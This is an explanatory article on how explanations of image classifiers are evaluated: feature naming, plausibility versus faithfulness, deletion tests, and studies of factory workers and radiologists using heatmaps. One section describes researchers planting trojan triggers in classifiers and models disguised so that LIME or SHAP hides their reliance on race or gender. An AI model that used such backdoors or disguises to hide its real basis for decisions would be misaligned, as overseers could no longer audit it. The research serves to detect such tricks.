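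Of 16,384 features, only 288 (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, which is roughly the score expected from guessing. Many names were too general. For example, 17 features got the description "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", which would fit a large share of X-ray reports. The best names were specific, such as one about placing or removing chest tubes, which scored 0.96.

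Either the features or the judge, GPT-4o, could have caused the low scores. GPT-4o saw only text, because Bouzid and colleagues didn't trust it to read X-rays, so it could have rated a feature that responds to a faint shadow as meaningless. The 1.8% also isn't directly comparable with MedGemma's 70 and 83 out of 100, since Bouzid and colleagues scored nearly every feature and Wesp and colleagues scored a preselected group.

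The strongest models of 2026 interpret images much better than GPT-4o, but still unevenly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, more than half of them with images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, while individual people got 91% on the original versions of the questions. But when models had to answer all four variants of a question correctly four times each, the top five succeeded on an average of only 86% of the question groups. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

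In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 2,876 visual questions that three people had all answered correctly, and removed those that models found easy. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% in at least one of three tries. It solved 83.4% of the questions about fine differences but only 27.5% of those about counting. The low scores partly reflect the choice of hard questions, but the difference between them shows that a model can be good at one visual skill and poor at another.

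Neither benchmark tests models on images that require expertise to interpret. A model that can distinguish two similar everyday objects may fail to recognise a cribriform gland, or may recognise it only some of the time. A factory could test a model on its own images by having the model and two inspectors judge the same 100 feature names. If the model agrees with each inspector about as well as they agree with each other, it could judge the remaining names, with an inspector checking a random sample.

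### How to pick a convincing circuit

Published examples of named units and subnetworks may be much clearer than typical ones, because researchers choose which to show. Räuker and colleagues, among others, consider such cherry-picking common in interpretability research.

The objection is especially serious for subnetworks because there are so many. If a circuit consists of one unit from each of three layers, and each layer has 500 units, there are 500³ = 125 million possible circuits. Even if only one in a million looked like a sensible mechanism by chance, researchers would have 125 to choose from. A drawing in which "thin line" and "metallic shine" feed into "cracked joint" may therefore be only a good hypothesis.

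Finding a subnetwork that performs a task doesn't prove that the original network could perform it, because the search can create the ability. Researchers have made networks perform tasks merely by deleting the weights that didn't help.

One reply is that striking examples help people form hypotheses and build intuition in early research. Critics accept this as long as tests follow. Another reply is that some circuits have passed thorough tests, notably a curve-detecting circuit in an image classifier. Critics find that evidence convincing, but they point out that people could easily guess how a network might detect a curve, while companies use neural networks for tasks where nobody can write down the solution.

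The best answer is to remove the researcher's freedom to choose. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* drew units at random, and Bouzid and colleagues scored 99.5% of all features. Zimmermann and colleagues made their predictions before collecting people's answers. The random removals in the Gleason study serve a similar purpose by showing how much effect removing an arbitrary set of features would have.

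### The evidence on whole subnetworks

Almost all of this evidence concerns single units, single features or sets of features from one layer. Zafeiriou and colleagues removed up to 34 features at once, but all came from the same autoencoder, and the researchers didn't trace how the grading network combines "cribriform" with other evidence. Domain experts didn't check a complete subnetwork in any of these studies.

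The residual replacement model comes closest to testing the concept names, because its circuits preserved much more of a label's score than random sets of features did. This is evidence that the selected features matter together, but it doesn't show that their names are right. The labels were also everyday ones.

A named subnetwork is also harder to get right than a named feature. If a circuit has ten features and each name has an 80% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even if all the names are correct, the connections could be wrong and important features could be missing. An inspector could help check the names one at a time, but only experiments on the network can test the connections.

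## Does an explanation that experts accept show how the model decided?

Many researchers treat plausibility, or agreement with people, as the main sign of a good explanation. In a review by Nauta and colleagues, 68 of the 181 papers that introduced an explanation method and tested it quantitatively (38%) scored plausibility, more than scored any other property. Jin, Li and Hamarneh cite this figure in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, along with a study in which 8 of 25 machine learning practitioners (32%) chose an explanation method for its plausibility. They recommend against choosing methods this way, partly because an expert would judge the same heatmap the same way even if it came from a different network.

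### A true explanation that scores zero

Wang and Wang demonstrate the problem in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* with a very simple classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so each product is exactly what that pixel contributed to a label's score. A heatmap of these contributions is therefore true by construction. The hottest pixel was always inside the reference box drawn around the digit, a hit rate of 100%.

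They then changed one weight per label so that the top-left pixel always contributed the most. This raised every label's score by the same amount, so every image kept its label and the accuracy stayed at 79.51%. But the hit rate fell to 0%, even though the heatmap showed the calculation correctly both before and after the change.

This heatmap shows what made up the score for 7, and the corner was the largest part of that score. The corner raised the score for 1 by the same amount, so an explanation meant to compare the labels couldn't use it to show why the classifier chose 7 over 1.

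Wang and Wang also altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, which raised an untrained VGG-16's accuracy on them from 0.1% to 99.96%. Grad-CAM heatmaps for the untrained network looked much worse than those for a trained one. The untrained network had never learned what any object looks like, so a heatmap that neatly outlined the object would have been harder to believe.

The opposite mistake, a convincing but false explanation, is easy to produce. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems that add a text generator to a model and train the generator on explanations written by people. If a factory trained such a generator on its inspectors' reports, the generator would learn to write "crack in the solder joint" for boards with cracked joints, even if the classifier used only the lot number.

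Choosing the most plausible of several existing methods carries a similar risk. Jin and colleagues compared 16 heatmap methods on networks that grade brain tumours. Methods whose heatmaps fell more on the tumour also produced misleading explanations more often, meaning plausible heatmaps for scans where the network gave the correct label a low probability. This is to be expected, because the choice of method doesn't change the network's predictions, so a method that generally moves its heatmaps onto the tumour will also do so when the prediction is wrong. The 16 methods also differed in faithfulness, so it is unclear how strong the effect would be among faithful methods alone.

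Plausible heatmaps may also persuade experts. Jin and colleagues analysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded tumours with a classifier's help and rated from 0 to 10 how closely each heatmap matched their own judgement. The average rating was 6.5 for the 649 final decisions that agreed with the classifier and 3.8 for the 95 that didn't. Some of this difference may arise because surgeons who already agree with a label are likely to rate its heatmap more highly.

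### When agreement is still useful

Some researchers reply that users care more about whether an explanation makes sense to them than about how the algorithm works. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users never said they wanted to understand the algorithm's mechanics, and argues that they may benefit more from explanations that draw on domain knowledge and familiar reasoning. It also acknowledges that an explanation can be meaningful to a user without being faithful to the model or even true. A new inspector might learn about solder joints from such an explanation, as they could from a textbook, but would not learn that the classifier uses lot numbers.

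*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people can't understand an explanation unless it is plausible, and can't use one they don't understand. Jin and colleagues give a counterexample in which a network labels a picture "bee" and the heatmap marks the flower. The heatmap alone is confusing, but a caption identifying the marked region as a flower helps the viewer understand that the network associates flowers with bees. The explanation is then clear but still implausible, because a flower is a bad reason to call an insect a bee.

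Experts may be able to use an explanation's plausibility to check individual labels. If the heatmap for "high-grade tumour" lies on healthy tissue, a doctor has a reason to doubt the label. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) lists this check among the main purposes of explanations in critical tasks, but requires the explanation to be faithful to the model first.

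Checking labels in this way also works only if heatmaps look worse for wrong labels than for right ones. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time and an inspector 80%, and the heatmaps lead the inspector to accept 70% of the right labels and 70% of the wrong ones. If the inspector decides the rest alone and is right on 80% of them, the team's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87, below the classifier's 0.9. Jin and colleagues prove that, in this simple setting, a team can never be more accurate than its better member if plausibility is independent of whether the label is right. In their earlier tests on two medical tasks, they found no statistical difference in plausibility between heatmaps for right and wrong labels.

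Agreement with experts can be evidence of faithfulness if engineers already know that the network relies on the right thing. Wang and Wang point out that a faithful explanation of such a network will also be plausible, so a heatmap that experts reject must be wrong. A factory could create this situation by training a classifier on photographs that are identical except for the crack. The inspectors' outlines would then show what the network must have used. DFKI, a German research centre for AI, likewise says in its online catalogue of evaluation methods that a reference based on how the data were made can test faithfulness, whereas one based on human judgement tests plausibility.

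For an ordinary network, nobody knows in advance what it relies on, so researchers have developed tests of faithfulness that don't involve experts.

### Giving the network random weights

To test whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned, an engineer can copy the network, replace the copy's weights with random numbers, and make a new heatmap for the same image. Randomizing the weights removes what the copy had learned about solder joints, so its heatmap should look different. If it looks the same, the original heatmap can't have depended on what the network learned.

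Adebayo and colleagues introduced "sanity checks" for heatmap methods in 2018. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that these checks showed the methods can be insensitive to a network's weights or to the labels. An edge detector is the extreme case, because it doesn't use the network at all.

Passing this test doesn't prove that a heatmap is faithful. When Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to their wafer-map classifiers, the heatmaps for one convolutional network, ResNet18, showed almost the same blob in the upper left corner for every wafer. For another, DenseNet121, the blob was usually in one of the lower corners. The heatmaps' average correlation with the positions of the faulty chips was 0.04 for ResNet18 and 0.02 for DenseNet121. Because these heatmaps differ between networks, they might well change when the weights do and so pass the test.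 But a heatmap that is nearly the same for every wafer can't explain why the network labelled one wafer "scratch" and another "ring".

### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test checks whether the regions that a heatmap ranks highest matter to the network. It removes pixels in order of their heatmap values, highest first, and records the network's score for the label after each step. An insertion test adds pixels to an empty image in the same order. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test.

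The area under the curve summarises each test in one number. Suppose an engineer measures the score for "defective" at four points for two heatmaps of the same board:

| Test | No pixels | One third | Two thirds | All pixels | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, heatmap A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, heatmap B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| Insertion, heatmap A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
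| Insertion, heatmap B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.40 |

Averaging each pair of neighbouring scores, then averaging the results, gives the area. For the first row, the pair averages are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, so the area is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.30. A low area is better for deletion and a high one for insertion, so heatmap A does better on both tests.

The test should track the label's score, not just whether the label changes. Suppose region A of a photograph adds 5 points each to "cracked" and "dull", region B adds 3 points to "cracked" only, and "dull" gets 2 points from elsewhere. "Cracked" wins by 8 to 7. It still wins by 3 to 2 without region A, but loses by 5 to 7 without region B. Region B seems more important if we look only at the label, even though region A adds more to the "cracked" score. Wang and Wang show that this can happen even with linear classifiers.

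A more serious problem is that the score may fall just because the network wasn't trained on images with missing pixels. In one test of VGG-16, removing random pixels initially lowered the score faster than removing those that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Removing random pixels leaves many small holes scattered across the image, which may disturb a network more than the one large hole left by removing Grad-CAM's adjacent pixels.

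To separate these effects, Wang and Wang removed pixels at random from a larger set of Grad-CAM's highest-ranked pixels. The score fell faster than when they removed pixels in Grad-CAM's order or completely at random, so both the location and the scatter of the pixels mattered. Methods that produce speckled heatmaps, such as plain gradients, therefore have an advantage in deletion tests that is unrelated to faithfulness.

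### Wafer maps: zeros or blur

A deletion test has to replace each removed pixel with some value, and the choice of value can decide which method scores best. Jia and colleagues tested four networks on wafer maps, replacing the removed pixels with zeros. Averaged over three training runs, the deletion score was 0.211 for a vision transformer with Attention Rollout and between 0.432 and 0.525 for the other three networks, all with Grad-CAM. The vision transformer had the best (lowest) score but was the least accurate classifier, so a better deletion score doesn't imply a better network.

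They then used one training run of each network and 198 images to compare zeros with blurring:

| Network and method | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| vision transformer, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

With blurring, both convolutional networks overtook both transformers. Blurring replaces a pixel with a mixture of its neighbours, so some of a compact cluster of faulty chips may remain visible, which counts against a heatmap that marks the cluster precisely. Jia and colleagues prefer zeros for wafer maps because zero is the background value, so setting a chip to zero is a natural way to remove it. Photographs of circuit boards have no equivalent value.

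As a control, they also applied RISE to all four networks. The scores ranged from 0.091 to 0.130, which suggests that the large gap in the first test came from the explanation methods, not the networks. RISE also did better than every other method, perhaps partly because it finds important regions by setting parts of the image to zero, as the test does. But on photographs of industrial products from MVTec AD, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks where the two were compared.

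The MVTec AD photographs come with outlines of the defects, so Jia and colleagues could compare agreement with people and deletion scores directly:

| Network and method | Overlap with defect (IoU) | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| vision transformer, Attention Rollout | 0.244 | 0.770 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.141 | 0.671 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.133 | 0.413 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.509 |

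The vision transformer's heatmaps matched the defects best but had the highest, and therefore worst, deletion score. A factory that chose heatmaps by their overlap with inspectors' outlines would have picked the ones that did worst on this test of faithfulness. However, the table covers only one training run of each network, and some networks may tolerate missing pixels better than others. A network that can still recognise a defect from the remaining pixels will get a high deletion score even if its heatmap is good.

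### Breast MRI: when random order does as well

Poolpol and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They compared four ways of removing a patch. Three replace it with a fixed value: an extreme black, an extreme white, or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer ignore the patch in its calculations, so the network never sees an artificial replacement. These were the deletion scores for three of the methods and for patches removed in random order:

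| Removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

All three heatmap methods were clearly better than random order with attention masking, but hardly better with black patches. The black patches were probably so unlike a real scan that they lowered the score wherever they were, so that test alone could wrongly suggest that none of the methods found anything the network used. Attention masking avoids this problem but works only for transformers, so a factory with a convolutional network would need another solution.

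The comparison also depends on whether a method can explain a particular label, which Grad-CAM can do but Attention Rollout can't. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's heatmaps over all three labels, its score with attention masking went from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than Attention Rollout's 0.413. Grad-CAM was therefore ahead only when it could use information about the label.

The classifier was right for only 57% of the 116 test scans. Poolpol and colleagues rightly argue that an explanation method should describe a weak network as faithfully as a strong one, but the methods might still rank differently on a stronger network. In one malignant example, most of the methods that explain one label highlighted the lesion, so a radiologist who looked only at that example would have had little reason to prefer one over another, even though their deletion scores differed considerably.

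### Pedestrians: the score follows the detector's confidence

In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) tested D-RISE on the detector YOLOv8s with 300 pedestrians from each of two collections of street scenes, PIE and JAAD. The study used D-Deletion, an existing adaptation of the deletion test for detectors. D-Deletion tracks the detector's confidence in the box that best matches the original box, multiplied by the IoU of the two boxes.

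The deletion test made explanations of confident detections look less faithful, largely because the detector's scores for them start higher. In PIE, the average deletion score, for which lower is better, was 0.083 for the third of pedestrians with the lowest confidence and 0.200 for the third with the highest. Suppose the detector's score for a clearly visible pedestrian falls from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 as the program removes pixels, and its score for a faint one falls from 0.2 to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. Both halve at every step, so the heatmaps do equally well in relative terms. The areas under the curves, 0.35 and about 0.09, differ only because the faint pedestrian's curve starts lower.

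The correlation between the deletion score and the detector's starting score was 0.82 in JAAD and 0.70 in PIE, which makes it hard to compare explanations for detections with different starting scores. A factory would have the same problem if it compared explanations for obvious cracks with those for cracks detected with low confidence. Dividing each curve by its starting score could correct for this, but the result becomes unstable when that score is close to zero.

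Florez-Zela instead compared pedestrians with similar starting scores. In the three middle groups, with starting scores between 0.2 and 0.8, PIE's deletion scores were still 0.034 to 0.048 higher than JAAD's. The same explanation method can therefore get different results for the same detector on different streets. The cause is unclear, because matching the starting scores doesn't remove every other difference between the collections, such as the pedestrians' size in the image. Whatever the cause, a deletion score from one factory production line may not hold for another.

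### Planting a cause

Deletion tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows the true reason for the network's decision. Researchers can get around this by training a network to rely on a feature they chose, then checking whether a heatmap highlights it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, did this with hidden triggers called trojans. They pasted small pictures into some training images and changed those images' labels. The network learned, for example, to label almost any photograph containing a smiley as "bullfrog". The four triggers of this kind worked in 92% to 98% of cases.

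They then used 16 methods to make heatmaps for two networks on 100 images with triggers, and measured how well each heatmap matched the trigger's location. They used an edge detector for comparison, and only Occlusion consistently beat it. Five other methods, including LIME, were modestly better than the edge detector on average. The remaining ten, including Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, did no better on average.

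This is strong evidence against trusting heatmaps just because they look sensible, since the networks had learned the triggers well and the triggers were large, each 64 pixels wide in a training image 224 pixels wide. But the scoring may have been too strict for some methods. If a network needed only the smiley's eyes, a heatmap that marked only the eyes would be right but would score poorly because it didn't match the whole trigger. The test may also have favoured occlusion, which hides compact blocks, because the triggers were compact. Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion has trouble with very small or large features and with combinations of features.

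Tests with other planted causes have also had mixed results. Jin and colleagues summarise two. In one, which covered five image classification tasks, explanations were only sometimes reliable at revealing misleading cues. In the other, two of six methods did well at finding a planted cue in a network that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays.

A heatmap can reveal a trigger only if the engineer has an image that contains it. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested programs that generate pictures meant to make the model give a particular label, and asked people to guess the trigger from the pictures. They found these programs more practical than heatmaps for finding faults, though still far from perfect.

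### Testing without a reference or altered inputs

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, set three requirements for a measure of explanation quality. It should take into account the case being explained, take into account the model, and not depend on how the model responds to unrealistic inputs. Comparing an explanation with an inspector's outline fails the second requirement because the outline is the same for every model. A deletion test fails the third because deleting parts of an image can make it unrealistic.

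Their own measure, AXE, is based on the idea that an explanation should name the features that best predict the model's output. It works on tables of data, such as loan applications, and has four steps:

1. Take the few features that the explanation ranks highest for one case.
2. Find the most similar cases in the data, comparing only those features.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for these neighbours.
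4. Repeat for every case and calculate the share of correct predictions.

Suppose a model labels a factory's boards from a table of measurements. It labels one board defective, and an explanation names crack length as the most important feature for that board. AXE takes the five other boards with the most similar crack lengths. If the model labelled four of them defective, AXE predicts "defective" for the first board and counts the prediction as correct because it matches the model's label.

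Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that base decisions on race or gender but are disguised so that LIME or SHAP attributes the decisions to a harmless feature. AXE scored the true explanation above the false ones in all ten comparisons. Of two measures that alter the inputs, one did so in only seven and the other in three. The disguise works by making the model behave differently on artificial inputs, so tests that use such inputs can also give wrong results.

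AXE isn't yet suited to circuit-board photographs because it requires a feature to mean the same thing in every case, and a pixel in the same position may show solder in one photograph and bare board in the next. A version for images would have to compare named properties, such as crack length, rather than pixels.

AXE also measures whether the features in an explanation predict the classifier's output, not whether they cause it. If almost every cracked board comes from the bad lot, crack length and lot number predict the output about equally well, so AXE would give both explanations a high score. To find out which one affects the output, the factory has to change one without changing the other.

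### What a combined test should contain

*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) recommends checking that an explanation method is consistent before comparing its output with human annotations. For the same reason, engineers should test faithfulness before they ask experts for a verdict. For the circuit-board classifier, a combined test could look like this:

1. Train a copy of the network with a planted cause, such as a small sticker on the boards labelled defective. The heatmap method should find the sticker more reliably than an edge detector does.
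2. Give another copy random weights, and reject the method if its heatmaps hardly change.
3. Run deletion and insertion tests on the real network, with at least two ways of replacing pixels and with random heatmaps for comparison. Compare only heatmaps that explain the same label, and group the images by starting score.
4. Change the supposed cause on real boards. For example, photograph the same boards with a different lot number, or before and after someone repairs the joint.
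5. Show inspectors the heatmaps for both right and wrong labels, mixed with control heatmaps, and report how often they accept each kind.

The fourth step gives the most direct evidence about a particular cause, because the photographs are real and only one thing has changed. It should carry the most weight if the deletion tests disagree. Hospitals can't do this as easily because they can't change a patient's tumour, but they can scan the same tissue sample on two machines. Engineers can also switch off named features inside the network, as the Gleason study did.

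Passing the first three steps doesn't prove that every heatmap is faithful, but the factory shouldn't show inspectors heatmaps from a method that fails. If a method passes and its heatmaps mark the lot number, the factory should print a different number on the same boards and see whether the classifier's labels change. If they do, it needs to retrain the classifier, even if the inspectors preferred a heatmap that marked the joint.

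## Do explanations help experts catch wrong labels?

Explanations can make an inspector who checks a classifier's labels more accurate overall without helping to catch wrong labels, because the inspector can also err by overruling right ones. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 circuit boards "sound" or "defective" and gets 950 right. Without heatmaps, an inspector accepts 90% of the right labels and overrules 60% of the wrong ones, which makes 855 + 30 = 885 correct decisions. With heatmaps, the inspector accepts 98% of the right labels but overrules only 40% of the wrong ones, which makes 931 + 20 = 951. The inspector's accuracy rises from 88.5% to 95.1%, but the number of wrong labels accepted also rises, from 20 to 30.

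A study therefore has to report both rates. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports them for two randomised experiments, one with factory workers and one with radiologists. Both groups were more accurate with heatmaps, but only the factory workers caught more of the wrong labels.

### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

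In the summer of 2021, 56 employees of a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, inspected photographs of printed circuit boards on a computer. Senoner and colleagues excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The other 48 averaged 13.8 years of work experience. Each judged 200 photographs in at most 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board. In 28 of the photographs, the board had a missing, wrong or faulty component.

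All the workers saw a photograph of a faultless board for comparison, along with a quality score from 0 to 100 computed by a program. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the program could be wrong, but not how often it was. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faultless boards that a worker approved and the share of defective boards that the worker rejected. Someone who approved everything would score 50%. The last column shows how the program would have done by itself if it had rejected every board with a score below 90:

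| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

Heatmaps reduced both kinds of mistake without slowing the workers down: both groups took about five seconds per board. This is strong evidence that the heatmaps helped, because the workers knew the products and were randomly assigned to work with or without heatmaps, and the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

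Workers who saw only the program's score would have done better by always following it. Those with heatmaps beat the program by an average of only 0.7 percentage points, although 73% of them beat it.

The evidence on wrong predictions also comes from very few photographs. The program found 26 of the 28 defects, and its balanced accuracy implies that it passed 169 of the 172 faultless boards, so it was wrong about only five boards. The published percentages are consistent with 26 workers with heatmaps overruling 126 of 130 wrong predictions, and 22 workers without heatmaps overruling 95 of 110. The difference was statistically significant, but all 240 decisions were about the same five boards, and other mistakes might have been harder to spot.

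### A heatmap that shows where to look

The Siemens heatmaps marked places where a board seemed to differ from a faultless one. A worker could compare each marked place with the same place in the reference photograph. If a component was missing, the defect was real, and if the two photographs matched, the alarm was probably false. The worker didn't need to know how the program arrived at its score, so a heatmap from an unrelated program would have been just as useful if it had marked the same places.

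The experiment therefore shows that pointing inspectors to suspected defects helps. It doesn't show that the heatmaps were faithful, and it included no control heatmaps to test how much the content of a heatmap mattered. If a factory's classifier relied on lot numbers, a separate program that marks deviations might help inspectors find more defects without them learning what the classifier relied on.

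Senoner and colleagues also repeated the task with people recruited online who had no experience with the products. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers, so most of the benefit did not depend on that experience.

Explanations that highlight the wrong place can do harm. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2024) simulated inspection in a chocolate factory in two experiments. Participants decided whether a mould contained any faulty bars and always knew whether a classifier had labelled it faulty. In half of the experiment, they also saw highlights that marked the supposed fault.

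The highlights made people faster. People also made fewer errors when the classifier had detected a fault and the highlight was on it, but more errors when the highlight was on an intact bar and the fault was elsewhere in the mould. In those cases the label "faulty" was correct, but a person who checked only the highlighted bar could mistake the label for a false alarm and pass the mould.

Eye-movement recordings help explain this. When participants saw highlights, they spent less time searching the rest of the mould, so they looked at the actual fault less often. Individuals differed greatly, so the average may not describe a particular inspector well.

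The task was also simpler than most inspection work, since the bars had the same arrangement in every image and any deviation in the chocolate counted as a fault. According to *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, basic research with simple, artificial images had typically found that visual cues have benefits but no drawbacks. The harm from misplaced highlights is more notable because it appeared in such a uniform task. Inspectors might be even more tempted to skip the areas outside the highlight on a crowded circuit board, where searching them would take longer.

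An explanation might also change what an inspector counts as a fault. A board with a missing component is clearly defective, but people can disagree about how large a scratch or an air bubble must be to count as a defect. In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller and Knoll use images of faulty chocolate bars to study whether explanations can shift these subjective standards. If explanations can, comparing inspectors' verdicts with a fixed set of right answers would miss part of their effect.

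### Radiologists accepted more labels, right and wrong

Senoner and colleagues ran their second experiment online in early 2024. Each of 113 radiologists in the United States judged 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lung lesion. As in the factory experiment, all of them saw a score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group also saw heatmaps marking the regions most relevant to the program's prediction.

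| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| X-rays with lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

All of the improvement with heatmaps came from X-rays without lesions, and the heatmaps didn't help the radiologists find more lesions. Going by the figures, radiologists wrongly reported a lesion in about 32% of the lesion-free X-rays when they had only the score, and in about 23% when they also had heatmaps. This is a benefit because each false alarm can send a healthy patient for a CT scan.

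But the radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer wrong predictions. The program was again wrong about only five images, so the difference is about a third of an X-ray per radiologist and may be due to chance. Even so, the experiment provides no evidence that heatmaps helped radiologists catch the program's mistakes. The heatmaps made radiologists more likely to agree with the program, which improved accuracy because the program was right about 45 of the 50 X-rays.

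The results probably differed from those in the factory because radiologists had no image of the same patient's lungs without the lesion to compare the marked region with. If a heatmap marks a faint shadow, the radiologist still has to decide whether it is a lesion, which is the hard part of the task. The heatmaps may also have been less accurate. In the chest X-ray benchmark described earlier, Grad-CAM overlapped with radiologists' outlines of lung lesions much less than a second panel's outlines did.

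Lay people also tend to accept wrong labels that come with explanations. Kim, Meister and colleagues found this for Grad-CAM and for three networks designed to be easy to interpret. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with example patches from training. Participants believed 54% to 63% of these three networks' wrong predictions about bird species, compared with 67% for Grad-CAM.

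In a test with four explanations to choose from, participants shown Grad-CAM heatmaps picked the one for the correct species 71% of the time when the classifier was right. When it was wrong, they did so 26% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The heatmaps contained some information about which species the classifier favoured, but they didn't help people notice when it favoured the wrong one.

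### What the comparison group sees

Kim, Meister and colleagues compared their participants with chance, not with people who had no explanations. They hid the names of the species, so a group without explanations could only have guessed. This design can show whether explanations let people tell right predictions from wrong ones, but not whether people would have done better without them.

In 2021, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had included such a group. They showed 320 lay people photographs with a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. About half of the participants judged everyday objects and the other half judged dog breeds. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw one of four aids:

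- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small part of an image that best preserves the label's score
- a map of the most conspicuous object, from a separate program that ignores the classifier
- the three most similar training images with the predicted label

A third of the labels were right. Another third were ordinary mistakes, and the rest were mistakes that the researchers had caused by altering the photographs very slightly. The table shows how often people judged the labels correctly:

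| Additional aid | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| most conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference to either group and did no better than the map of the most conspicuous object, which contains no information about the classifier. For dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or with similar images than with the confidence score alone.

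Heatmaps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues excluded the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. For everyday objects, a rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 55% was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and heatmaps raised this to as much as 88.8%. But most labels in a realistic mixture are correct, and Nguyen and colleagues found that people generally accepted more labels when they saw explanations, so some of this gain may have come from agreeing more often, as it did for the radiologists.

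For dog breeds, the same kind of rule was right 81.1% of the time. People shown confidence scores did worse than the rule, with or without heatmaps. Only people shown similar training images did better, at 82.9%. Viewers can spot a mistake by comparing similar images with the photograph, much as the Siemens workers could compare two boards. The similar images stopped helping when the altered photographs made the classifier confuse breeds that look nearly identical to a lay person.

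The choice of comparison group also has a large effect on averages across studies. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which people chose between possible answers. It used the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. A value of 0.5 means that one group's average was half a standard deviation better than the other's.

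People who had predictions and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52, but better than people who had only predictions by just 0.09. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from the predictions. A study that compares inspectors who have a classifier and heatmaps with inspectors who have neither can't show that the heatmaps were useful.

Even 0.09 may be too high. The average was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, not significantly different from zero. It was 0.11 in studies with some concerns about bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Common problems were missing information about how researchers assigned participants to groups and the exclusion of participants after assignment.

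On the same scale, heatmaps improved the factory workers' balanced accuracy by about 1.0 and the radiologists' by about 0.5, judging by the standard errors that Senoner and colleagues report. Haag's analysis, which doesn't include these experiments, covers all kinds of data, and many of its tasks are very different from inspection, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a beer review is positive. The results also varied considerably between studies, so the effect in a particular factory could be quite different from 0.09. But the Siemens result is unusually large, and a factory without reference photographs or clearly visible defects shouldn't expect to match it.

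### Judging the image or predicting the classifier

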